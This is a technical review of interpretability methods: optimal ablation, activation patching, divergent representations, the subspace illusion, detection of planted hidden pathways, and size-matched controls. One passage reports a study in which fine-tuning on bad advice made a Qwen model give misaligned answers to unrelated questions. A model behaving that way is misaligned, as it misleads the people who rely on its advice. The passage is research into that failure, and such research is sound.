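Evaluating a circuit requires ablating every edge outside it, so the experimenter has to fit many constants together. ACDC cannot search for circuits using fitted constants, because the best values change with every edge it tests for removal. Li and Janson therefore introduced uniform gradient sampling, which learns the probability that each edge belongs to the circuit. At each training step, the method blends a random selection of edges with their replacement values and uses the gradients to update the probabilities. It can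 adjust the constants at the same time.

Li and Janson tested two tasks in GPT-2 small, indirect object identification (IOI) and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model completes a sentence such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. On IOI, the best circuits with 1,000 edges had 32% lower loss under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. In their slides, they cite the 32% difference as evidence of spoofing. Counterfactual ablation removes no more information than optimal ablation, so deletion cannot explain its higher loss.

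The circuits found by hand also looked much better under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the manual circuit on IOI and 42% less on Greater-Than. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer edges than the manual ones had 84–85% less loss on IOI and 70–84% less on Greater-Than. Li and Janson reason that careful manual analysis had probably found the important components, so the other methods must be exaggerating the manual circuits' losses.

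That inference assumes that the manual circuits are nearly right. Another explanation for the same numbers is that fitted constants compensate for whatever a circuit lacks, and so narrow the difference between good and mediocre circuits.

### What "best performance" leaves out

Suppose a head adds the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt. Fixing its output at that vector changes nothing, so its optimal gap is zero, even if the model fails without the vector. The optimal gap therefore measures only how much a component helps by responding to differences between the prompts in the dataset. To prune this head safely, an engineer would have to keep its constant output as a bias.

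With a component ablated, the model may also reach its best performance through a mechanism that it does not normally use. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation could use such "dormant" mechanisms, but they think a model is unlikely to have many of them for a complex task, because redundancy wastes capacity. IOI fits this argument poorly, since GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over part of the task when other heads are ablated. Any ablation can activate a backup, but fitting the constant to minimise the loss favours values that let the backups work well. A small optimal gap is therefore good evidence that the model can perform well without the component's information, but weaker evidence that it normally does.

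Li and Janson do not claim to define importance precisely, and they defend their measure partly by its usefulness. They call optimal ablation canonical only "in a certain sense". The proof supports this limited claim by showing that the method gives the unique smallest gap among total ablations, but the smallest gap may not always be the quantity of interest. If Miller and colleagues are right that the type of ablation determines the task a circuit has to perform, a researcher who wants the circuit to produce a behaviour from scratch should not give it fitted constants.

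### Can the constants do part of the task?

A constant can convey anything that holds for every prompt, such as the fact that the next word is a name, but not which of two names is right on a particular prompt. Mean ablation over task prompts has the same property, but fitting the constants selects for values that improve the predictions. Fitting also adjusts many numbers, about 18,000 in GPT-2 small if every head and MLP block gets a constant.

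Li and Janson raise this objection themselves: with enough freedom, optimal ablation could behave like fine-tuning. They answer that replacing a component's output with a constant only removes computation, since the later layers can still perform only the transformations they already contain. For circuits, they also limit the freedom by using one constant per component, shared across token positions and all ablated edges leaving the component. They acknowledge that a separate constant for each edge might increase the model's computational capacity.

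Their experimental check compares optimised circuits with random ones of similar size.

| Task and replacement | Loss of random circuits | Loss of optimised circuit |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, mean | 4.529 | 0.264 |
| IOI, optimal | 2.723 | 0.176 |
| Greater-Than, mean | 1.010 | 0.033 |
| Greater-Than, optimal | 0.900 | 0.029 |

The constants cannot make an arbitrary set of edges perform either task. Li and Janson fitted them for only 200 batches in this test, compared with 10,000 in their main experiments, but they report that further fitting did little to improve a smaller sample of the random circuits.

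The test does not rule out a weaker form of the objection. On IOI, random circuits had 40% lower loss with fitted constants than with means. Some of this reduction may come from less spoofing and some from task knowledge stored in the constants. The comparison does not show how much comes from each, or how much the constants help a circuit that is partly right. One could fit constants for a nonsensical task, like the one that revealed a problem with the weight-sparse circuits, and see whether the search still finds a small circuit.

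### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Few later studies have used optimal ablation as its inventors intended. Li and Subramani list it among the alternatives to zero ablation, but they check their own results only with mean ablation. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included a simplified form in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Fitting the constants jointly with the circuit was not feasible, so they computed the constants beforehand and used them in edge attribution patching, which quickly estimates from gradients the effect of ablating each edge.

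Mueller and colleagues scored circuits by their distance from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is best. On IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits found with fitted constants scored 0.30, those found with means 0.29, and those found with counterfactual activations 0.03. They expected counterfactual activations to do best, because the benchmark also evaluates circuits with them. In a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, counterfactual activations did worst. The area under the detection curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for counterfactual activations, 0.77 for fitted constants and 0.78 for means. These results give no reason to prefer precomputed fitted constants to means for this search method, but they do not cover jointly fitted constants. Mueller and colleagues also warn that optimal ablation takes prohibitively long in larger models.

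*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. It fits all the constants for a fixed circuit together, then checks whether the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 held-out IOI prompts. The table shows how often the manual circuit chose the same name as the model.

| Replacement | Where the model is right | Where the model is wrong |
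|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal | 100.0% | 10.0% |

With fitted constants, the circuit gave the right name on nine tenths of the prompts that the model got wrong. It therefore performed the task better than the model it was meant to explain, even though Zhang and colleagues had fitted the constants to match the model's full output distribution. The model got only about 1% of the fitting prompts wrong, so those prompts had little weight in the average loss.

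Resampling performs less well than the table suggests. Zhang and colleagues compared prompts the model answered correctly with prompts it answered incorrectly, where its preference was equally strong. The resampled circuit disagreed with the model on 29% of the prompts the model answered correctly. Some of the circuit's agreement with the model's mistakes therefore probably comes from switching indiscriminately between the names when the choice is close.

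The constants are not the main reason the circuit fails to reproduce these errors either, since it missed most of them under mean ablation too. In a separate test with mean ablation, Zhang and colleagues added 63 attention-head outputs to the circuit, each from one head at one kind of token position. This raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, and agreement on the other prompts fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The omitted outputs affect what the model does, but mostly on rare prompts, so leaving them out barely changes the average loss.

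On a second task, predicting the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function, the manual circuit agreed with the model more often with fitted constants than under mean ablation. Agreement rose from 77.1% to 81.6% where the model was right, and from 35.8% to 42.5% where it was wrong. The IOI result shows that fitting the constants can make a circuit better at the task but less faithful to the model, though this does not always happen.

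Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, require an explanation to hold under the most damaging removal they can find, whereas optimal ablation looks for one favourable way to remove everything outside the circuit. They split the weight matrices of a small language model with 67 million parameters into many simple pieces, and they train the decomposition so that each input needs as few pieces as possible. The model's output should stay the same when they remove the unneeded pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, including combinations that an optimiser has selected to do the most damage. A circuit that works only with carefully fitted constants would fail a requirement of this kind. However, their method removes weights instead of replacing activations, so its losses are not directly comparable with Li and Janson's.

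## Internal states the model never reaches in normal use

Replacing an activation with one recorded on another real input can still put the model in a state it never reaches in normal use. Chan and colleagues preferred randomly sampled activations to means because a component may never output its mean, but resampling makes only the replaced value realistic. The surrounding activations still come from the current prompt, and perhaps no single input would produce both. This problem only partly overlaps with spoofing.

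### Real values in unreal combinations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove the point in two dimensions. Suppose that the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

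√(r² + r²) = r√2,

which is 41% beyond the edge. More generally, coordinate patching always stays inside a set of activations only if the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. Among convex sets (those without dents or holes), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. In such a box, the value of one coordinate places no limit on the values of the others. For any other convex set, the proof guarantees that some pair of natural activations produces an off-distribution one, but it does not say how often typical pairs do.

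Replacing a layer's activations at every token position with those from another prompt avoids the problem, because the rest of the run is then the same as a normal run on that prompt, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) points out. But such a patch cannot show which part of the layer matters. With smaller patches, the measured effect also depends on the state of the other components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that these interactions make some components of the IOI circuit look more important than they are and hide others entirely.

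Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move activations. One, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to find a direction or subspace where copying the activation's value from one prompt to another changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that imperfectly reconstructs an activation from a combination of a few features.

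| Method | Change to the activation | Model | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | adds the difference between two conditions' average activations | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 100 contexts, 4 token positions |
| Sparse autoencoder | substitutes the reconstruction | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2,000 activations |
| Boundless DAS, which also learns the size of the subspace | swaps the learned subspace between prompts | a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model | 1,000 activations |

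Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance that the points in one set would have to move to match another set. Their baseline was the distance between two sets of natural activations. The distance exceeded this baseline for all three methods. They caution that this shows only that divergence occurs, not that conclusions drawn with these methods are wrong.

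### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless, in their terms, if it lies in directions that have no effect on later layers. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, then adding a vector v from the null space of W (the vectors for which Wv = 0) doesn't change the result, because W(h + v) = Wh. Divergence can also be harmless outside the null space. Suppose two numbers in an activation usually rise and fall together, but later layers use only the sign of the second. Patching in a smaller second number with the same sign creates an unnatural combination but leaves the output unchanged.

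Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. Grant and colleagues construct a small circuit with three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The circuit assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs sum to more than zero. Each class has two possible inputs. The experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to the activations of the class B inputs to try to make the circuit classify them as A.

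| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, but the first works through unit 3, which no natural input activates. An experimenter who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that the patch had reproduced the circuit's normal way of recognising class A.

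As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. The sum falls to zero, which they take to confirm that the divergence caused the effect. But that mixture is the average of the two class A activations, and a point between natural activations can be as unrepresentative as one outside them. The circuit gives this average a sum of zero too.

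A divergence may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the circuit, the patched input is still assigned to class A when a separate context value is below 0.75, but it is assigned to a third class, C, when that value is above 0.75. Without the patch, no context value below 1 would produce class C. Testing every context is infeasible, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing several and reporting the size of any divergence outside the null space.

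Whether a divergence does harm depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. A change in the null space of W doesn't affect a claim about the layer's output, but it may invalidate a claim about individual neurons, because their contributions to the output can change in ways that cancel out. A hidden pathway may not matter to an engineer who only wants to control the model's behaviour, but it undermines the claim that the model normally produces the behaviour through that pathway.

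### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda described a specific form of pernicious divergence in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. To patch along a direction v of length 1, the experimenter changes the current activation h to

h + [(h′ − h) · v] v,

where h′ is the activation on the other input. The patch can change the output as expected even if the model never uses v to carry the information. It is enough for v to combine two unrelated directions. The first differs between the inputs but has no effect on later layers. The second could affect the output but normally stays constant, so it is dormant.

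Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first value is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant and the third carries the signal. Suppose an experimenter patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that weights the first two values equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying only the third value would have given the same output.

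They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, and tested it on held-out names and sentence templates. One search covered the neurons of the MLP block in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the task. Another covered the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

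| What the patch replaces | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP block, the ignored part lies in the null space of the block's output matrix, which contains at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neuron activation space. For the residual stream, it is the part that does not affect the name movers' queries. Removing the ignored part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but little of the residual-stream direction's. Makelov and colleagues expect similar directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two communicating components. After replacing the block's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with a stronger effect, so the effect does not depend on anything the block has learned.

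Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, obtained nearly the same IOI results but drew different conclusions. They agree that such directions will be common, but they consider this an ordinary feature of the geometry of activations. Natural differences between inputs usually extend into the null space, so even a genuine direction can have a part that the model ignores. They also consider the evidence from real models weak. The MLP patch made the model choose the wrong name on only 4.2% of prompts, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure.

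Wu and colleagues object that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can be trivial. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the answer stays the same. This example fits the IOI result poorly, because GPT-2 small starts with odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name, and a 46.7% fall in the logit difference cuts them to about 6 to 1. Their case against a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

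Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion rejects the genuine direction in the copying network. When they remove the ignored part of the third direction, the patch keeps only 20% of its effect. However, they leave the remaining part at its reduced length. A patch along that direction requires a length of 1, and rescaling to that length restores the full effect. Rescaling also restores the full effect for the illusory direction, because only one direction affects this network's output. We therefore cannot use the toy network to tell whether the test works. The test is more informative in GPT-2, whose MLP blocks can affect the residual stream along 768 directions.

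The remaining disagreement is about which units an explanation should use. The MLP block might contain two directions that both carry the name's position but normally cancel out, and a patch along one of them would stop them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely that every such block contains meaningful signals that cancel almost exactly, especially since the effect survives random weights. They also accept that rotating the hidden values of the copying network would make the illusory direction look like the genuine one. But a comparable rotation in a transformer would mix the activations of different components, and they regard these components as separate units because attention heads and MLP blocks appear to do different kinds of work.

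The later paper *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to directions that are active on natural inputs. In its hypothetical example, one direction distinguishes "man" from "woman" and an unrelated one controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. By linking the two, DAS could make the subject's gender appear to determine the verb's number. Sutter and colleagues found such links in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. A search for dormant directions would miss these links because the controlling direction is active.

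A broader warning sign is a learned direction that has a larger effect than the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so if one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must push the output in the opposite direction. On the CausalGym benchmark, the median DAS score was two to three times the score for patching the whole state. In their own experiments, most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of changing the entire input instead of rewarding ever larger effects. By this standard, both learned directions in the IOI table have inflated effects, although the excess is much smaller for the residual stream.

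### Detecting hidden pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions rely on a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by planting such pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. They added 24 units at a time, each with the output

max(0, u · x − b),

where x is the input to a later MLP block and u is a fixed direction. They set b above the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt, so the units stayed silent until an intervention pushed the activations further. Switching the units off then revealed whether a successful intervention had depended on them.

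The study covered 1,405,500 interventions. Liu and Chen tested the planted pathways on two tasks, choosing between "he" and "she" and making a verb agree with its subject, and they added IOI for the unmodified models. Three of the four pathway designs were visible in individual units: one used new silent units, one drove a single existing neuron, and one drove 64 existing neurons. The fourth acted through 128 neurons but kept each within its natural range, so only their combination was unusual.

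Liu and Chen scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range of average scores across models and tasks.

| Detector | Visible in individual units | Within natural ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from similar natural activations (local PCA) | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for natural variation | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
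| Grant and colleagues' test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projecting, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The first two detectors examine only the patched activation. Their scores often fall below chance, perhaps because a small change can alter the model's decision through a hidden pathway, while a genuine success needs a larger change. Grant and colleagues' test adds the unusual part of the patched activation to other natural activations and checks whether the output changes.

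Liu and Chen's method reruns the model while keeping each later neuron within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer. If the preference for that answer weakens, the intervention relied on unusual activity. The method works well for visible pathways, but a high score on them is only a sanity check, because clamping a silent unit is almost the same as switching off the planted pathway. Unusual combinations of neurons that each look normal are a harder test. Projecting the activations onto nearby natural patterns before clamping helps in most cases, but on the pronoun task it still scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B.

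*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, labels a patch pernicious if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2 and its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in output. Successful patches usually meet the second condition, so the label depends mainly on a distance that Liu and Chen found unreliable. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a better comparison. Its interventions moved activations by similar amounts at the position of interest and at the next one, but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence. General disruption probably doesn't explain this difference, although a hidden pathway specific to the position of interest still could.

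Optimisation makes hidden pathways a greater concern because it can select for interventions that use them. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible pathways. On the pronoun task, those pathways supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81–100% of DAS's successes. On verb agreement, they did so in 0.2–76% of successes.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range activity. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the direction it had first found and the main direction of natural variation. On verb agreement, 49 of the 154 successes then relied on out-of-range activity. Checking for such activity caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the planted pathways were visible, but at most 2.6% when they were designed to stay within range. The low rate in unmodified models is therefore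 weak evidence against within-range pathways.

### Keeping patched activations close to natural ones

Grant and colleagues try to prevent divergence while DAS is learning. Their counterfactual-latent (CL) loss compares the patched activation ĥ with h_CL, the average of natural activations that have the properties the patch is supposed to produce. The training objective becomes

L_total = L_DAS + ε · ½[‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − cos(ĥ, h_CL)],

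where ε controls the strength of the penalty. In the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε reduced divergence without lowering the accuracy of the interventions. On artificial data with ten classes, a version that used only the CL loss, applied to the relevant directions, reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy stayed above 99%.

The CL loss also helped the learned directions transfer to classes outside their training set. Across 30 training runs, lower divergence correlated with higher accuracy on those classes (R² = 0.73). But the runs used three different combinations of losses, so differences other than divergence may explain part of the correlation.

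The loss is an imperfect remedy for pernicious divergence because it also penalises harmless divergence and pulls activations towards an average that may not be a natural state. In the three-unit circuit, for example, the average for class A does not count as class A. Liu and Chen did not test the loss, but their results suggest that a patched activation can be close to natural ones and still use a hidden pathway.

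Liu and Chen instead penalise unusual activity in later layers. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, this cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on visible planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal, the penalty made successes rarer, but at least 92% of the remaining successes still depended on the planted pathways.

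## Measuring the size of an intervention

To attribute the damage from an ablation to a component's content, a researcher needs a control, a second intervention of the same size that removes something else. Researchers have recently measured size in at least five ways, and a control matched on one measure can be a hundred times too small on another.

### Five measures of size

Let h be the activation and Δ the vector that the intervention adds to it. The norm of a vector is its length, written ‖h‖ for the vector h.

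| Measure | Definition | What can still differ between interventions of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Count | number of heads, blocks or features altered | how much each one contributes |
| Rank | number of independent directions removed | how much of the activation lies along them |
| Relative norm | ‖Δ‖ / ‖h‖ | how sensitive later layers are to the direction of Δ |
| Share of squared norm | ‖Ph‖² / ‖h‖², where Ph is the part of h along the removed directions | the same sensitivity |
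| Off-target KL | average KL divergence from the intact model on unrelated text | how far the activation moves, and the effect on other text |

Projecting out a direction subtracts Ph from h, so Δ = −Ph, and the share of squared norm is the square of the relative norm. A mean ablation is not a projection, so relative norm is the natural measure for it. The dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues tracks how much of one particular signal remains, which differs from what any of the five measures captures.

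Dividing by ‖h‖ is important because the scale of the residual stream varies with depth and between models. For example, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model towards asking a clarifying question instead of answering. The strongest steering vector had a norm of 12, about the same as the median norm of the residual stream at that layer (12.1). It raised the rate of clarifying questions from 40% to 86%.

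Adding a vector to change a model's behaviour is called steering. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, choosing settings that lowered accuracy only slightly on three benchmarks. Even among these settings, the models' loss on Wikipedia text rose with the relative norm of the added vector (rank correlation 0.82), so size alone predicts a good deal of the unintended damage.

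### Why equal rank is a weak match

Suppose the residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, and an experimenter projects out a random direction v of length 1. No axis is favoured, so on average v captures an equal share of the activation's squared norm:

E[(v · h)²] / ‖h‖² = 1/5,120 ≈ 0.02%.

Suppose a concept direction carries 2% of the squared norm of a 5,120-dimensional activation. Removing it takes away about 102 times as much squared norm (0.02 × 5,120) as removing a random direction does on average, although both interventions have rank one. Removing the concept direction moves the activation by 14% of its length (√0.02), compared with about 1.4% for a typical random direction. An experimenter would have to project out about 102 random directions together to remove 2% of the squared norm.

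Such gaps are likely because real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a direction estimated from differences between activations tends to be one along which they vary a lot. If removing that direction changes the model's behaviour and removing a random one does not, the reason may be only that the first removal was larger.

Nadaf (2026) acknowledges this limit in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a study of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions. After fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad advice, the model gave misaligned answers to 27.7% of questions on other topics. Nadaf had already extracted a "persona" subspace of up to four directions at each of three layers by comparing the model's activations on prompts that described the speaker as reckless or as careful. Projecting out this subspace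 throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5%.

A random subspace of rank four carries only about 0.08% of the squared norm on average, and the persona subspace carries much more. Nadaf did not run a control that matched the persona subspace's share, so the experiment cannot distinguish an effect specific to that subspace from the effect of ablating any subspace the model uses heavily. Nadaf also used only one random subspace. The three training runs varied the fine-tuning, so they don't measure how much the result would vary between random subspaces.

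A companion experiment avoids the first problem because adding vectors of equal norm moves the activation equally far, whichever way they point. Adding more of the persona direction to the original model raised the rate of misaligned answers, up to 45.4%, while adding a random vector of the same norm produced none.

Two projections described as having "equal norm" can still differ in how much they remove. Jalal-Kamali also projected out the clarifying-question direction at all 80 layers, which reduced the behaviour from 21 to 9 of 50 prompts in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 of 50 in the other. Projecting out a random direction "of equal norm" left the counts at 19 and 23. But the length of the vector that defines a projection does not change its effect, so this control matches only the rank. The random projection did have some effect, since it changed the text of 42 and 44 of the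 50 completions. These counts do not show that the two projections were similar in size, because one changed word can alter everything the model writes after it.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to divide the effect of removing a concept's direction by the effect of removing a random one. For each of 17 concepts in 29 models, Henry took the direction between the average activations on sentences with and without the concept. Projecting it out reduced the separation between the two groups of sentences in the final layer by 66.3% on average, while projecting out random directions reduced it by 0.07%. The median ratio was 2,552, which Henry declines to call an effect size. The effect of a random direction is close to 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream, so the ratio roughly doubles when the width doubles, even if the concept matters no more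 than before.

Henry relies instead on the finding that removing the concept direction reduced separation more than removing any of ten random directions, in all 472 combinations of concept and model. This refutes the idea that removing an arbitrary direction would destroy the separation. But Henry had already excluded 21 combinations in which removing the concept direction did not reduce separation. The random removals were also tiny disturbances, so beating them is only weak evidence that the concept direction would beat a disturbance of its own size. The outcome measure also favours the concept direction by construction, because separation is the distance between the same two averages that define the direction, divided by the spread within the groups.

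### What equal norm rules out

Controls of equal norm have supported some claims about particular directions and refuted others. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) examined 72 altered prompts on which a model failed. Moving the activation halfway towards its value on the original prompt rescued 51.4% of the failures, compared with 2.8% for random steps of equal length and 1.6% for random steps perpendicular to the correction. The length of the step therefore cannot explain the rescues. Each correction came from that prompt's own original, so the result does not show that a single direction would repair all the prompts.

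*CogBias* (2026) steered models along learned directions to reduce cognitive biases. In all eight combinations of direction and model, the reduction was statistically indistinguishable from the effect of 100 random directions of the same norm. In the combination with the largest difference, the bias score fell by 0.116 with the learned direction and by 0.087 with the random ones (p = 0.187). Most of the reduction probably came from disrupting the model generally rather than from controlling a bias.

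Random directions can also shift behaviour consistently one way. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), some larger Qwen models drifted noticeably towards English when the experimenters added random vectors, although the learned language direction was more effective. Researchers should therefore measure the effect of random vectors and compare the intervention against it, rather than assume it is zero.

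A random vector of equal length can still be an atypical disturbance, because a vector drawn evenly from all directions is nearly perpendicular to the few directions along which activations usually vary. It may have too little effect on later layers to be a useful control, or too much because the input is unfamiliar. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) therefore used alternatives based on random activations with the mean and covariance of real ones, and on real activations from other text.

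*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), a study of sparse-autoencoder features meant to suppress personal information, uses a different solution. Some random directions had larger effects than the selected features, and the researchers suspected this was because the random directions were unnatural. As a second control, they replaced each selected feature's direction with those of 20 other features from the same autoencoder, and kept the length of the push the same at every token.

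Norm matching is also possible when an experiment removes many features together. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions both directly and after writing out their reasoning. During the direct run, they then subtracted the features that were active in both cases and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. One control removed the same number of other active features, but those could be weaker, so a second control removed random features until the norm of the subtracted vector matched that of the shared features. Both controls changed the answer's probability very little, while removing the shared features lowered it nearly as much as removing the same number of the strongest features.

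Neither the number of features nor the norm can explain that result. But some features active in both runs may be ones the model needs for any answer, such as features that set the format. Removing them would lower the answer's probability even if they had nothing to do with the reasoning.

### Shuffled and sign-flipped ablations

Kousar and Zia built their controls out of the ablation itself. They studied MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which read an image patch by patch and carry information forward in a running state. A mean ablation of a block with output x and average output x̄ adds Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream. For each block, the researchers also added two altered versions of Δ:

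- The shuffled version moves the numbers in Δ to different channels (coordinates), using the same rearrangement for every image.
- The sign-flipped version keeps each number in its channel but reverses the sign of about half of them.

If Δ = (3, 0, −1), a shuffled version is (0, −1, 3) and a sign-flipped version is (−3, 0, −1). All three have length √10 and enter the network at the same place. The content effect of block b is the difference in the damage, in percentage points:

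C_b = 100 × (accuracy under the altered version − accuracy under the real ablation).

A positive C_b means the real ablation hurts more than a disturbance of the same size. Kousar and Zia measured C_b on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 object classes, and averaged over ten shuffles per block. They ran the same test on two classifiers without Mamba blocks, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, to check that the test could detect content.

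| Model | Average damage per block | Average content effect | Range across blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T (smallest) | 0.34 | −0.016 | −0.16 to +0.19 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | −0.010 | −0.33 to +0.25 |
| MambaVision-B (largest) | 0.11 | +0.037 | −0.01 to +0.13 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +0.071 | −1.25 to +1.01 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −0.108 | −8.75 to +4.22 |

In MambaVision-T, the 90% interval for the average content effect runs from −0.044 to +0.016 points, well inside the ±0.10 points that Kousar and Zia had chosen, after a pilot, as the limit for calling the damage equivalent. The real ablation of the block that seemed most important did 1.13 points of damage, more than for any other block, but the shuffled versions did 1.29. An ordinary ablation study would have concluded that this block's computation was especially important, but the test gives no reason to think so.

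Position explains the ranking better. Disturbing one attention block by about 19% of the stream's norm caused a drop of 0.58 points, while disturbing a Mamba block by the same proportion caused a drop of 0.08. Because the Mamba blocks always come before the attention blocks within a stage, the experiment cannot separate the effect of block type from that of depth.

The average content effect is weaker evidence than its narrow interval suggests, because positive and negative effects cancel. DeiT-Small also has a small average, although the effects in its individual layers range from −8.75 to +4.22. The results for individual blocks are more informative. After correction for multiple tests, the content effect was significant in only one of the 12 blocks in MambaVision-T, compared with seven of 12 in DeiT-Small and eight of 12 in Swin-T.

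Small damage also leaves little room for a large content effect. Kousar and Zia therefore computed a content share,

R = √[ Σ max(C_b² − v_b, 0) / Σ d_b² ],

where d_b is the damage from ablating block b and v_b is the sampling variance of C_b, which would otherwise inflate the result. R is 0 if the shuffled versions reproduce the damage in every block, and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage. It was 0.20 for MambaVision-T, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. Relative to the damage, content therefore mattered about as much in MambaVision-T as in Swin-T. What distinguishes MambaVision is mainly that it loses so little accuracy when any one block is gone.

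The conclusion also depends on the measure and on the images. Real and shuffled ablations differed by up to about 0.1 nats in their effect on the log-probability of the right class, but they changed its rank among the 1,000 classes almost equally, so they differed mostly in their effect on confidence. On images with added noise, the real ablation of one early Mamba block reduced performance by 4.1 points more than the shuffled version did. For the block that had seemed most important, the shuffled version reduced performance by 4.0 points more than the real one.

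### Is a shuffled disturbance a fair comparison?

Shuffling can put a large number into a channel that normally carries only small ones, and this can do much more damage than the real ablation. In the first attention layer of DeiT-Small, the real ablation lowered performance by 1.4 points, while the shuffled versions lowered it by 10.1. If shuffling had done similar extra damage in MambaVision, it could have hidden a content effect.

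The sign-flipped version tests this because it keeps every channel's usual magnitude. It gave nearly the same average content effect in MambaVision-T, −0.005 points (90% interval −0.036 to +0.030), so misplaced large values are an unlikely explanation. But this version is a weaker control, since about half the channels receive exactly what they receive in the real ablation, and the new combination of signs may be unnatural.

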